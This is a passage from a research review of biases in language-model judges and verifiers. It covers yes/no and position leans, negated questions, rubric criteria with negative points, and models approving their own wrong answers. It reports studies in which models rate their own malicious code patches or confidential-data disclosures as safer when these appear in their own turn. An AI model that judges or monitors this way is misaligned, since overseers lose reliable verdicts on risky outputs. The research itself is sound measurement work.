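Three configurations had a bias close to zero in the ordinary flip test, but for different reasons, according to the fit. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to evenly split on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a word or position effect would have been easy to detect, and neither appeared. Gemini 3 Flash was close to evenly split on only three, and the fit suggests that its leans towards "no" and towards the first option partly offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was so decisive that the dilemmas could reveal little about its susceptibility to either effect.

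Huang calls only the first of these robust and notes in the supplement that failing to detect a bias does not prove there is none. The fitted susceptibility for GPT-5.4-mini was −0.03, but the data were compatible with values from −0.12 to +0.09. The fit also covers only word and position, and the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters.

Huang tested the fitted model's predictions on ten new dilemmas, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. Reusing the old average would also have predicted the position effect better. The fitted model is more useful for explaining why an average effect is small than for correcting a particular answer.

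### The effect of reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers reduced the largest biases. In the ordinary flip test, Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank by 0.70 on matching questions, Haiku 4.5's by 0.31 and Opus 5's by 0.28.

Reasoning reduced some effects but not others. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6's position effect shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word effect stayed about the same. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22, but its flip test result barely changed between settings, so the flip test alone would not have shown the improvement.

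The setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning on 96.5 per cent of calls and Luna did none on 60.5 per cent. At another setting, Sonnet 4.6 could use up to 8,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than a word), but it used a median of seven. A developer who turns on reasoning to make a judge less biased should check that the judge is using it.

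### Free-text answers with transcription

If the answer words and labels cause the bias, a model can answer without them. Huang asked the models to say in their own words what they would do, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then separately recorded which course of action, if either, each reply had chosen.

The models rarely hedged. Both transcribers found a clear choice in 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the replies that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a choice, not which choice it had made. Changing the order of the options or the labels in the transcribers' own prompts never reversed a recorded choice.

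This agreement shows only that the replies were easy to read; they could still be biased. Huang compared the transcribed choices with the rating scale and found a median correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas. The choices correlated equally well with the yes/no answers once the word and position effects had been averaged out. These correlations show that the methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but a constant lean towards one course of action would not change them.

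Other comparisons of free and restricted answers have given mixed results. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models gave nearly the same common answers with and without a one-word limit. Asked for a tree, 94 per cent chose oak with the limit and 95 per cent without it. But the limit changed how the models ranked on distinctiveness, and the most common choice of painter from Vincent van Gogh to Picasso. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared eleven models with four human raters on 20 scenarios. None of the models differed significantly from the raters on a five-point scale, but nine did in open-ended answers. That comparison is small, but it suggests that free text can change the answer as well as remove a bias.

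A judge could similarly write an assessment in its own words, and a second model could record whether the judge accepted the output. The second model would have difficulty with assessments such as "mostly right, but one step is doubtful". Huang checked 120 replies chosen to be hard to classify, and agreed with the Claude transcriber on 88 per cent and with the GPT transcriber on 78 per cent. Nearly all the disagreements were again about whether the reply had made a choice. Reviews of essays or code could contain many more such cases than replies to moral dilemmas do.

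### From moral dilemmas to judges

Huang's estimates rest on few questions. The main analysis leaves out two of the 20 dilemmas because some models refused to answer them, so each contrast uses at most 18. The results can also change with the language of the prompt and over time. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put 18 dilemmas to eight models in Korean and English, and the probability of choosing a given option differed between the two languages by about 0.20 on average. Huang repeated some questions to Sonnet 4.6 after seven weeks and found that a measure of its position effect had roughly halved, although the model's name had not changed.

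Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so Huang could show that wording changed the replies but not which wording made them more accurate. The results would carry over to judges only if the biases came from the answer format rather than the moral subject matter, and if the judge's two questions were true opposites. Luna's results show how much that second condition can depend on the choice of words.

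The outputs would have to include some that the judge is unsure about. If Huang's fit applies to judges, wording would hardly affect the verdict on an obviously wrong answer but could decide a borderline one. A developer could test this by running the same combinations of question, order and label on outputs known to be correct or incorrect. Because the correct verdicts are known, unlike in the dilemmas, the developer could measure how each wording changes the true positive and true negative rates.

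There is already evidence that judges comparing two outputs can be influenced by position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) applied the same arithmetic to three judges that saw each pair in both orders and scored it from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). The DeepSeek and Qwen judges each favoured the second output by 0.33 points, though their scores still tracked quality. The Nemotron judge favoured the first so strongly that position dominated its verdicts.

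The list of permitted answers also affects judges' choices. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges chose the better of two summaries under two prompts, one of which also let them call the summaries equal. Among the pairs where a judge picked a winner under both prompts, the choice changed in 10 to 24 per cent, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

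Reading a judge's verdict from the probabilities of its first word, instead of letting it finish its reply, is a common shortcut that can distort measurements of these effects. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12 to 49 per cent of pairs. When forced to give one at that point, the judges picked whichever response came first. The shortcut changed the measured position bias by as much as 42 points, but in seven of ten conditions it changed accuracy by less than one point.

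## Negated questions and negative criteria given to model judges

Huang used approve/oppose questions to ask models for their own moral views. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, a January 2026 paper by Yerin Hwang and colleagues, tested judges with similar pairs of questions. Each of 14 models judged the same items twice, once for whether a property was present and once for whether it was absent. Even the most consistent model, GPT-5-mini, gave incompatible answers on an average of 5.7 per cent of items, and two small models did so on more than half.

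### Four tasks in two wordings

The judges were four OpenAI models, from o4-mini to GPT-5, and ten open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. All date from 2024 or 2025. The judges were prompted to think step by step, write a one-sentence reason and then answer yes or no. Only the jailbreak task used text written by models. In that task, the judges decided whether a response would help someone carry out a prohibited request.

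| Task | Items | Ordinary question | Negated question | Mean inconsistency (%) | Median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is it not truthful? | 25 | 14 |
| Jailbreaks | 300 | Did the response provide usable guidance? | Did it avoid usable guidance? | 25 | 11 |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is it non-toxic? | 18 | 6 |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text correct? | Is it incorrect? | 17 | 7 |

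The medians, calculated from the published results, are much lower than the means because a few small judges did very badly. The medians are about twice as high for "not truthful" and "avoid" as for "non-toxic" and "incorrect". The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the type of negation. However, "Is the answer not truthful?" is awkward English and, like the negated questions in *Framing QA*, leaves the meaning of "no" unclear, which may explain some of the contradictions on the truthfulness task.

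Hwang and colleagues measured random variation only for GPT-5-mini. When it judged each item three times with an unchanged prompt, its verdicts disagreed on 0.8 per cent of items, so chance explains little of its 5.7 per cent. But they included no control that reworded the question without changing its polarity. *BiAxisBias* found that ordinary rephrasing also changes some answers, so negation may not explain all of the remainder. The datasets come with correct labels, but the paper doesn't report the judges' accuracy under either wording, so it doesn't show which question produces better verdicts.

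### Inconsistency and lean

Let YY be the share of items on which a judge answers yes to both questions, and NN the share on which it answers no to both. Then

*inconsistency* = YY + NN

*lean* = (YY − NN) / 2

The lean is the judge's overall share of yes answers minus one half. Like Huang's flip-pair bias, it needs no answer key, because only inconsistent pairs move it away from zero. If a judge answers yes to both questions on 10 per cent of items and no to both on 5 per cent, its verdicts conflict on 15 per cent of items, but its lean is only 2.5 percentage points.

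The paper's main text describes the lean as "mean-centered", which could mean that zero stands for the average judge. The appendix instead subtracts 0.5. The published values average −1.3 points across the 14 judges, which fits the appendix, since values centred on the average judge would average zero. The lean is also half the size of the bias measure that Huang and Bhatt and Ivanova used, so +2.4 points here would be about +0.05 on their scale.

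The table shows seven of the judges. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published figures, with tasks weighted by size for both the lean and the inconsistency. In the paper, only the lean is weighted this way.

| Judge | Mean inconsistency (%) | Lean (points) | Yes to both (%) | No to both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3 | +0.2 | 32 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | +2.4 | 7 | 2 |
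| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5 | −18.2 | 11 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0 | +2.2 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | −0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | −0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | −1.4 | 1 | 4 |

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while the Qwen models were split. Most of these leans were small, but when GPT-5 contradicted itself, it was about four times as likely to answer no twice as yes twice. Llama 3.2 1B had almost no lean but contradicted itself on nearly two thirds of items, so a developer who checked only the lean would have picked one of the worst judges in the study.

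### Ignoring the negation

A judge can contradict itself without preferring yes or no. Suppose a model judges grammar perfectly but reads "incorrect" as "correct". Asked whether a sentence is correct and then whether it is incorrect, it will answer yes to both questions if the sentence is grammatical and no to both if it is ungrammatical. It contradicts itself on every sentence, but if half the sentences are grammatical, it answers yes and no equally often.

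If 70 per cent of the sentences are grammatical, the same judge has a lean of (70 − 30) / 2 = +20 points and appears to favour yes. The paper describes the truthfulness and toxicity sets as balanced, but not the grammar and jailbreak sets, so leans on those two tasks could partly reflect the mix of items. The average judge did lean more towards yes on grammar and more towards no on jailbreaks.

Llama 3.2 1B looks like a judge that ignores negation. It gave the same answer to "correct" and "incorrect" for 92 per cent of sentences, and its overall lean towards yes or no was close to zero. But opposite leans on different tasks could also cancel out to near zero, and the paper does not give each judge's lean by task. Qwen 2.5 3B is a clearer case of bias towards no, because Hwang and colleagues read its replies and found that it often answered "No" under both wordings. Qwen 2.5 14B had particular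 trouble with toxicity, contradicting itself on 71 per cent of those items but only 4 per cent of the grammar items. A general preference for yes or no would not explain that difference.

In the paper's examples from GPT-5, by contrast, the model understood the negation but changed its assessment of the response, and each verdict follows from the reason it gave. One response described a video game that glorified violence against civilians. GPT-5 said yes when asked if the response gave usable guidance, citing specific design elements. It also said yes when asked if the response avoided usable guidance, because the description was generic and lacked concrete steps. In another case, it answered no to both questions about a plan to steal from a charity, calling the plan too vague the first time and specific the second. Krosnick's account of people who look first for reasons to agree would fit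 the video game example but not the charity one.

Like Huang's flip pairs, these questions cannot separate a preference for a word from verdict attachment.

### Negation and probabilities

A judge that returns probabilities can contradict itself by degrees. If *A* is the statement that an answer is correct, probability theory requires

*P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1

The probabilities a judge gives to "correct" and "not correct" should sum to 1. A judge that gives them 0.7 and 0.6 exceeds that total by 0.3, and with a threshold of 0.5 it would accept both statements.

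In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the rule in September 2026 on 160 items. Some items asked whether one sentence followed from another, and others asked what a medical abstract concluded, so the models were not judging outputs. Each item had three possible labels, only one of which was correct. For each label, they asked "Is it true that the label is …?" and "Is it true that the label is not …?", making 480 pairs of questions. They chose this phrasing to avoid negative questions like "Is the label not …?", which people can take as leading.

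The study compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways, from the likelihood that its first word would be "yes" and by asking it to write down a probability. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts using the formulas above.

| Probabilities from | Mean departure from 1 | Yes to both (pairs) | No to both (pairs) | Inconsistency (%) | Lean (points) |
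|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 | 6.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 | 41.7 | −20.0 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 | 11.9 | +3.9 |

Qwen leaned strongly towards no when the researchers read its first-word probabilities and slightly towards yes when it wrote a probability, so its lean depends on the extraction method. Random variation was too small to explain the violations, since it would have produced an average departure of only about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen's first-word probabilities.

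To test whether the word "not" was responsible, Li and colleagues also reworded "not *X*" as "either *Y* or *Z*", which means the same thing when exactly one of three labels applies. Coherent probabilities must then average one third for the single-label statements and two thirds for either wording of the complement. Qwen's first-word probabilities averaged 0.24 for single labels, 0.50 with "not" and 0.43 with "either … or", so removing "not" moved the average further below two thirds. If Qwen had ignored the word, its average for the negated statements would also have been about 0.24.

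Its written probabilities were almost exactly right on average for single labels but about 0.05 too high for statements with "not". Jev's excess, by contrast, came mostly from the single-label statements.

Jev's answers were least coherent when its confidence was lowest, as Huang's fitted model would predict. The average violation was 0.142 for its least confident answers and 0.018 for its most confident. Qwen's first-word violations hardly shrank as confidence rose. It often gave a label a probability near zero but also gave a low probability to the statement that the label did not apply. Checking only borderline cases would miss many of the contradictions in a judge like this.

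### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, found a larger effect in moral dilemmas, but their question was less clear. They asked sixteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the models agreed with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". They then added the two agreement rates and subtracted one, which gives YY − NN, or twice the lean defined above. The result was −0.08 for American commercial models, +0.16 for models from Chinese developers and −0.54 for four small open models.

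They interpret a negative value as a failure to process negation and a positive one as acquiescence. The sign alone can't support that interpretation. The small models agreed with about 24 per cent of the "should" proposals and 23 per cent of the "should not" proposals. Models that overlooked the word "not" could produce those rates, but so could models that tend to answer "disagree".

Two human coders interpreted 198 of the replies. The automatic scoring counted 102 replies as endorsing the action, partly because it treated disagreement with "should not" as endorsement, but in 25 of those the model's reasoning opposed the action. For example, a model might disagree that the man "should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong. Such a model may have overlooked "not" or used "disagree" to express disapproval of the robbery. The prompt did not specify what the model should agree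 or disagree with, which may also be why the American commercial models disagreed with this proposal 98 per cent of the time.

The coders' labels suggest that true neutrality was rare. Someone who thinks an action is permissible but not required could coherently reject both proposals, but the coders found that view in only one reply.

### Criteria with negative points

Developers also build negation into scoring rubrics, which break an evaluation into separate criteria. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, doctors wrote criteria worth positive or negative points, and a judge decides whether each one is met. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, give the formula:

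*score* = (sum of the points for criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for recommending a doctor's visit and 4 for listing warning signs, and takes away 5 for recommending an unsafe dose. An ideal response meets only the first two criteria, so it scores 10/10. If the judge marks the third criterion as met because the response handled the dose well, the score falls to 5/10.

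To prevent this mistake, the HealthBench grader prompt includes a long explanation, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) and *RubricHub* (2026) reproduce. It tells the judge to report whether the response meets the criterion, even if meeting it is undesirable, and not whether the response is good. In one example, an assistant rightly warns a user that smoking is harmful, and the criterion is "fails to give the user accurate information". The judge must answer false because the response did give accurate information. A second example uses the criterion "Is overly verbose", which contains no negation.

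Negative points and negated sentences are separate difficulties for a model judge. *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for finance and law, has a negative criterion that reads "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that part of the US tax code is irrelevant. The sentence has no negation, but the judge has to answer "met" when the response has the fault. A negative criterion like "fails to mention the deadline" also contains a negation.

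Rubric designers handle the problem in different ways:

- *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) uses the opposite convention. If a criterion describes something to avoid, the judge marks it as satisfied only when that thing is absent.
- *NPCBench* (2026), a cancer-care benchmark, tells the judge to return "true" for an error only if it can identify the offending content. Omissions have their own rule, since there is no content to identify.
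- *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) has a separate prompt for pitfalls. The judge answers PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT, and the score is reversed afterwards.

The last approach seems least likely to confuse a judge, because "present" doesn't sound like praise and the judge doesn't have to work out the effect on the score. The *NPCBench* rule should reduce false accusations, but a judge that overlooks an error will return "false", which favours the response. Mixing the conventions would be worse than either mistake, because a judge that follows the "satisfied when absent" rule on a HealthBench rubric would penalise responses for avoiding errors.

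### Errors on reversed and negated criteria

Published agreement figures often do not show whether judges make more mistakes on negative criteria. In *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), three legal experts checked a Qwen3.6-27B judge's verdicts on answers to Chinese legal questions. The judge agreed with them on 79 per cent of criteria, but that figure combines positive and negative ones. For Plesner and colleagues, two experts checked 50 HealthBench verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be about 6 per cent, and this check did not separate positive from negative criteria either.

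A yes-saying judge would report both faults and good features that responses don't have. A judge that confuses "met" with "good" would make mistakes only on the negative criteria. Reporting errors separately for positive and negative criteria would help tell these judges apart.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when a criterion is reversed. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with responses from two small models and used a third model to reverse the criteria. The judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, failed to change its verdict for 83 per cent of the responses from Gemma and 68 per cent of those from Llama. In Hwang's simpler tasks, the same judge had failed to reverse its answer on an average of 17 per cent of items.

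Negation probably explains only part of this failure. In another experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed as expected in 38 per cent of pairs, so it often failed even when the criterion was not reworded. Some of the reversed criteria may also not have been exact opposites. For example, a response that never mentions a medicine meets neither "recommends the medicine" nor "advises against the medicine".

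A double negative gives a cleaner test, because the verdict should stay the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in an affirmative form and an equivalent negated form. One criterion required the counsellor to summarise the conversation in the final turn. Its negated form said that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". A judge that always leaned towards "met" would give the same verdict on both, so the lean alone would not create a contradiction, as it would in Hwang's design.

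In October 2026, six inexpensive judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, applied these criteria to 60 translated human conversations and 144 constructed cases. Their verdicts differed between the two forms in 12 per cent of cases with English criteria and 14 per cent with Korean criteria. Some of this is random variation, though the judges' verdicts were fairly stable when the same request was repeated. On the constructed cases, negation also made judges from different companies disagree more. Their agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in English and from 0.83 to 0.51 in Korean.

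For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the summary criterion to a case in which the counsellor did summarise the conversation. It marked the negated Korean version as violated and explained that the counsellor had summarised. Unlike GPT-5 in the jailbreak examples, it read the evidence correctly but applied the rule backwards. Someone who read only the explanation would not notice the error.

The negated forms were unusually awkward, and Claude wrote all the criteria without a human checking them, so the rates may not apply to ordinary rubrics. Han and Kim recommend stating requirements affirmatively where possible. For comparison, they ran Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning on. It gave different verdicts on the two forms in 3.5 per cent of the constructed cases with Korean criteria and in none with English ones. It is also larger than the other judges, so the improvement could come from its size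 or from the reasoning.

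## Why models accept their own wrong answers

Most of the judges discussed so far assessed text they had not written. Developers also ask models to check their own answers, and the models often approve the wrong ones as well as the right ones. Acquiescence is one possible reason, but several others would produce the same results in an ordinary test.

In *The Riddle of Reflection*, Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages. One riddle, whose answer is a map, describes cities without houses and forests without trees. Each model answered the riddles under seven prompts. It then saw each riddle again with its own answer and replied "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

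| Model | Riddles solved (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers rejected (%) | "Yes" replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7 | 99.6 | 7.7 | 94 |
| Mistral Saba | 18.2 | 86.3 | 43.6 | 62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1 | 96.6 | 10.4 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0 | 95.7 | 42.1 | 62 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most riddles and confirmed all its correct answers, but it rejected only 4.34 per cent of its wrong ones. Its share of yes replies was therefore

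0.3909 × 1 + 0.6091 × 0.9566 ≈ 0.97

Abhinav P M and colleagues call this overconfidence. But a model could answer yes 97 per cent of the time either because it is confident in nearly all its answers or because it is acquiescent.

They also conclude that better solvers are worse at recognising their own mistakes. Five models are weak evidence for this, and Llama 4 Maverick doesn't fit, since it solved few riddles but approved most of its errors. A strong model's remaining errors tend to come from harder riddles, so the models were not checking answers to equally hard riddles. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been reasonable, because the scoring required a match with one reference answer.

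### Four explanations

Acquiescence could make a model accept its own wrong answers, and so could leniency, which would pass anyone's bad work. The model might also accept them for either of two other reasons:

- Repeated error: it works through the problem again, goes wrong in the same place and finds that the two answers agree.
- Favour towards its own text: it goes easier on an answer that is marked as its own, for example by appearing in its earlier turn of the conversation.

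The table shows how each explanation predicts that the verdicts would change if a researcher altered one thing about the test.

| Explanation | Another model's wrong answer | Own wrong answer, no longer marked as its own | Question changed to "Is this answer incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | No change | No change | More rejections |
| Leniency | No change | No change | No change |
| Repeated error | More rejections | No change | No change |
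| Favour towards own text | More rejections | More rejections | No change |

Of the possible causes, only acquiescence predicts that the wording of the question affects whether a model accepts its own wrong answer. Most researchers have instead varied who wrote the answer or where it appears. Those experiments can show that acquiescence is not the whole explanation, but not how much of the effect it causes. Several causes could operate at once.

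### A model's own errors and other models' errors

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, called VeriMap, on questions about medical images. Six small open models answered questions from five datasets on topics such as anatomy, diagnosis and the position of a finding. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, and judged the answer "CORRECT" or "INCORRECT".

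On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers, ranging from 46 per cent for Phi-4 Multimodal to 92 per cent for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The published averages imply that they accepted about 81 per cent of their correct answers, only ten points more.

Acquiescence or leniency could produce those figures. To find out whether authorship also mattered, Jin and colleagues gave all six models the same 20,394 wrong answers without saying which model had written each one. They adjusted for how readily each model accepted errors in general, and for how acceptable each model's errors were to the others. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with 2.32 to 8.53 times the odds of accepting another model's. A model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70 per cent of its own at the lower ratio and 90 per cent at the higher one.

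Acquiescence and leniency apply equally to a model's own errors and to those of others, so they would give a ratio of 1. They could still be the main reason the models accepted so many errors by others. The answers had no authorship labels, so labels can't explain the difference either, although a model might recognise its own style.

The models favoured their own correct answers too. In a smaller sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, a model's own answers had an advantage of about 10 points when correct and 18 points when wrong. Jin and colleagues conclude from this gap that a general preference for their own output cannot explain the models' whole effect. But the gap came mainly from three of the six models, and Phi-4 showed a larger advantage for its correct answers. The advantage for correct answers also fits the repeated-error explanation, because a model's own correct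 answers all come from questions it can solve.

In another experiment, the models retried questions they had got wrong, without seeing their first answer. In 79.0 per cent of cases they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. (The figure in an appendix is 1,138 of 1,503 cases, or 75.7 per cent.) They found the correct answer only about 8 per cent of the time. Repetition is more likely on yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer, but the models corrected even fewer of their errors on open questions.

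This shows that the errors are stable, but not that a model solves the problem again when it verifies an answer. Jin and colleagues also tested a method that did solve it again and accepted an answer if it matched the fresh solution. False acceptance rose to 83–95 per cent, depending on the dataset. Ordinary verification therefore rejects some errors that a fresh solution would repeat, though some of those rejections were probably luck, because the models also rejected many correct answers.

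Some evidence also suggests acquiescence or leniency. Jin and colleagues took 255 cases in which Phi-4 had accepted one answer but produced a different one on a second attempt, and asked it to verify the second answer. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 73 per cent of cases. Where one answer was yes and the other no, it accepted both in 63 of 68 cases. A model that was only repeating an earlier error would have rejected the opposite answer. However, Phi-4 had already answered these questions inconsistently, so the rate would probably be lower in a random sample.

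The verdicts also depended little on the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one in the same dataset, the models still accepted 74 per cent of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 80 per cent of the correct ones. Some of the replacements may have shown the same finding, but the models seem to have approved many answers because the answers sounded plausible.

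False acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on a sample of general ones, so a fixed tendency to approve cannot be the full explanation. A tendency that appears mainly when the model is unsure, like the yes/no bias in Huang's fitted model, could produce that difference.

### Answers in the model's own turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues placed the same text in either the user's turn of a conversation or the model's to test whether models go easier on text that appears to be their own. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rated code patches and actions, such as forwarding confidential emails, for correctness or risk. In the baseline condition, the output appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the others, it appeared in the model's previous turn or earlier in the same reply.

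The models generally gave outputs better ratings when those outputs were in their own turn. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was in its own turn. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

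GPT-5 also became worse at distinguishing its working patches from its failing ones. When it rated them in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the patch was in its previous turn, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply.

Explicitly telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect when the patch stayed in the user's message. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

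Moving the text into the model's turn did not always produce the bias. In the coding tests, the bias was strongest when a model rated a patch it had written, and it often disappeared when another model had written the patch. The models may recognise something in their own text that strengthens the effect of placing it in their turn. In separate computer-use scenarios, though, the bias appeared even for actions the models had not generated.

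Acquiescence does not predict these results. Correctness ratings rose and risk ratings fell, whereas a tendency to agree or to choose high numbers would have raised both. Asking about both correctness and risk is close to asking a question and its reverse, but the two are not exact opposites because they are different properties.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar difference without asking for a verdict. Tsui inserted the same error into either the user's message or the model's own reply, and then let the model continue. In one example, the inserted answer to 1 + 1 was 3. The model corrected this when it came from the user but left it alone in its own reply. Tsui measured the difference as

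*blind spot* = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model goes on to reach the correct answer. If it recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 20 per cent of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 75 per cent. The average blind spot was 64.5 per cent across 14 open models that do not reason before answering. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot, where negative means that they recovered more often from errors in their own reply than from errors in the user's message.

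A preference for "yes" can't explain this blind spot, because nobody asked a yes/no question. The models may favour their own text, but the position of the error could also matter. A user's message calls for a response, whereas the model's reply already contained a finished answer, so the model could simply stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which suggests that the models often had not started to check the answer.

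Training data may be part of the cause. In several common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent.

The models could recognise many of the inserted errors, but moving an error into the user's message does little to help a model that would make the same mistake again. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made naturally, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, close to the 8 per cent of errors that the medical models corrected on a second attempt.

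### Reasoning that the judge can see

A model that checks its answer in the same conversation may also see the reasoning that led to it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested the effect of this by showing judges an answer either alone or with its reasoning. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3 8B answered 23.2 per cent correctly. It gives "overconfidence" as a share of the wrong answers, converted from the published figures, which are shares of all answers.

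| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only (%) | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning (%) | Correct answers accepted, answer only (%) | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

When shown the reasoning, the weaker judge accepted almost every answer. The stronger judges used it to find errors, but they also rejected many more correct answers. They could also be swayed, since every judge accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. A constant bias towards yes would not explain why the reasoning made the weaker judge accept more answers and the stronger judges reject more.

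The judges accepted answers partly because the reasoning was fluent. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, Qwen3 8B's acceptance rate fell from 91 to 61 per cent. Inserting such statements at the end lowered it only to 86 per cent.

They also asked three Qwen3 models to judge an answer immediately after writing it. Qwen3 8B accepted 61.4 per cent of its answers this way, and 61.7 per cent when it acted as an outside judge of the same kind of answer and reasoning. The 14B model also showed almost no difference, and the 32B model was slightly stricter with itself. Unlike the results from Khullar and colleagues, these results don't support the idea that models favour text in their own turn. The models were smaller than those Khullar and colleagues tested and the questions were factual,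 and the persuasive reasoning may have left little room for an answer's position in the model's own turn to raise acceptance further.

### Replacing the question

If a model repeats its mistake when it rechecks an answer, asking it a different question may work better. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had Llama 65B draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions and then revise the draft. For a list of politicians born in New York, one question might be "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"

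One test compared open questions with yes/no questions that contained the fact to be checked. A model drafted answers to 55 requests for lists, such as Mexican animated horror films, then used the questions to check and revise them. When the model answered each question separately, without seeing its draft, the share of correct items in the revised list was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. When it could see the draft, the share was 0.15 with both.

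Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with claims in yes/no questions whether they were right or wrong. This looks like acquiescence, but Kim and colleagues found that naming a candidate answer, as a yes/no question does, can attract agreement by itself. The difference of 0.03 is also small for 55 requests. Hiding the draft raised the share more, by 0.07 with open questions and 0.04 with yes/no questions, as we would expect if the model copied its earlier errors when it could see them.

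Hiding the first answer rarely helped the medical models, probably because they were answering the same question again. A checking question can be easier than the original. For example, saying where one person was born is easier than recalling a list of people born in a city. Llama 65B's lists of this kind were only about 17 per cent correct, but it answered about 70 per cent of the individual checking questions correctly.

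Jin and colleagues applied a similar idea to images in a procedure called MirageCheck. It rechecks only the answers that the model has accepted, using fresh conversations with the same model:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer.
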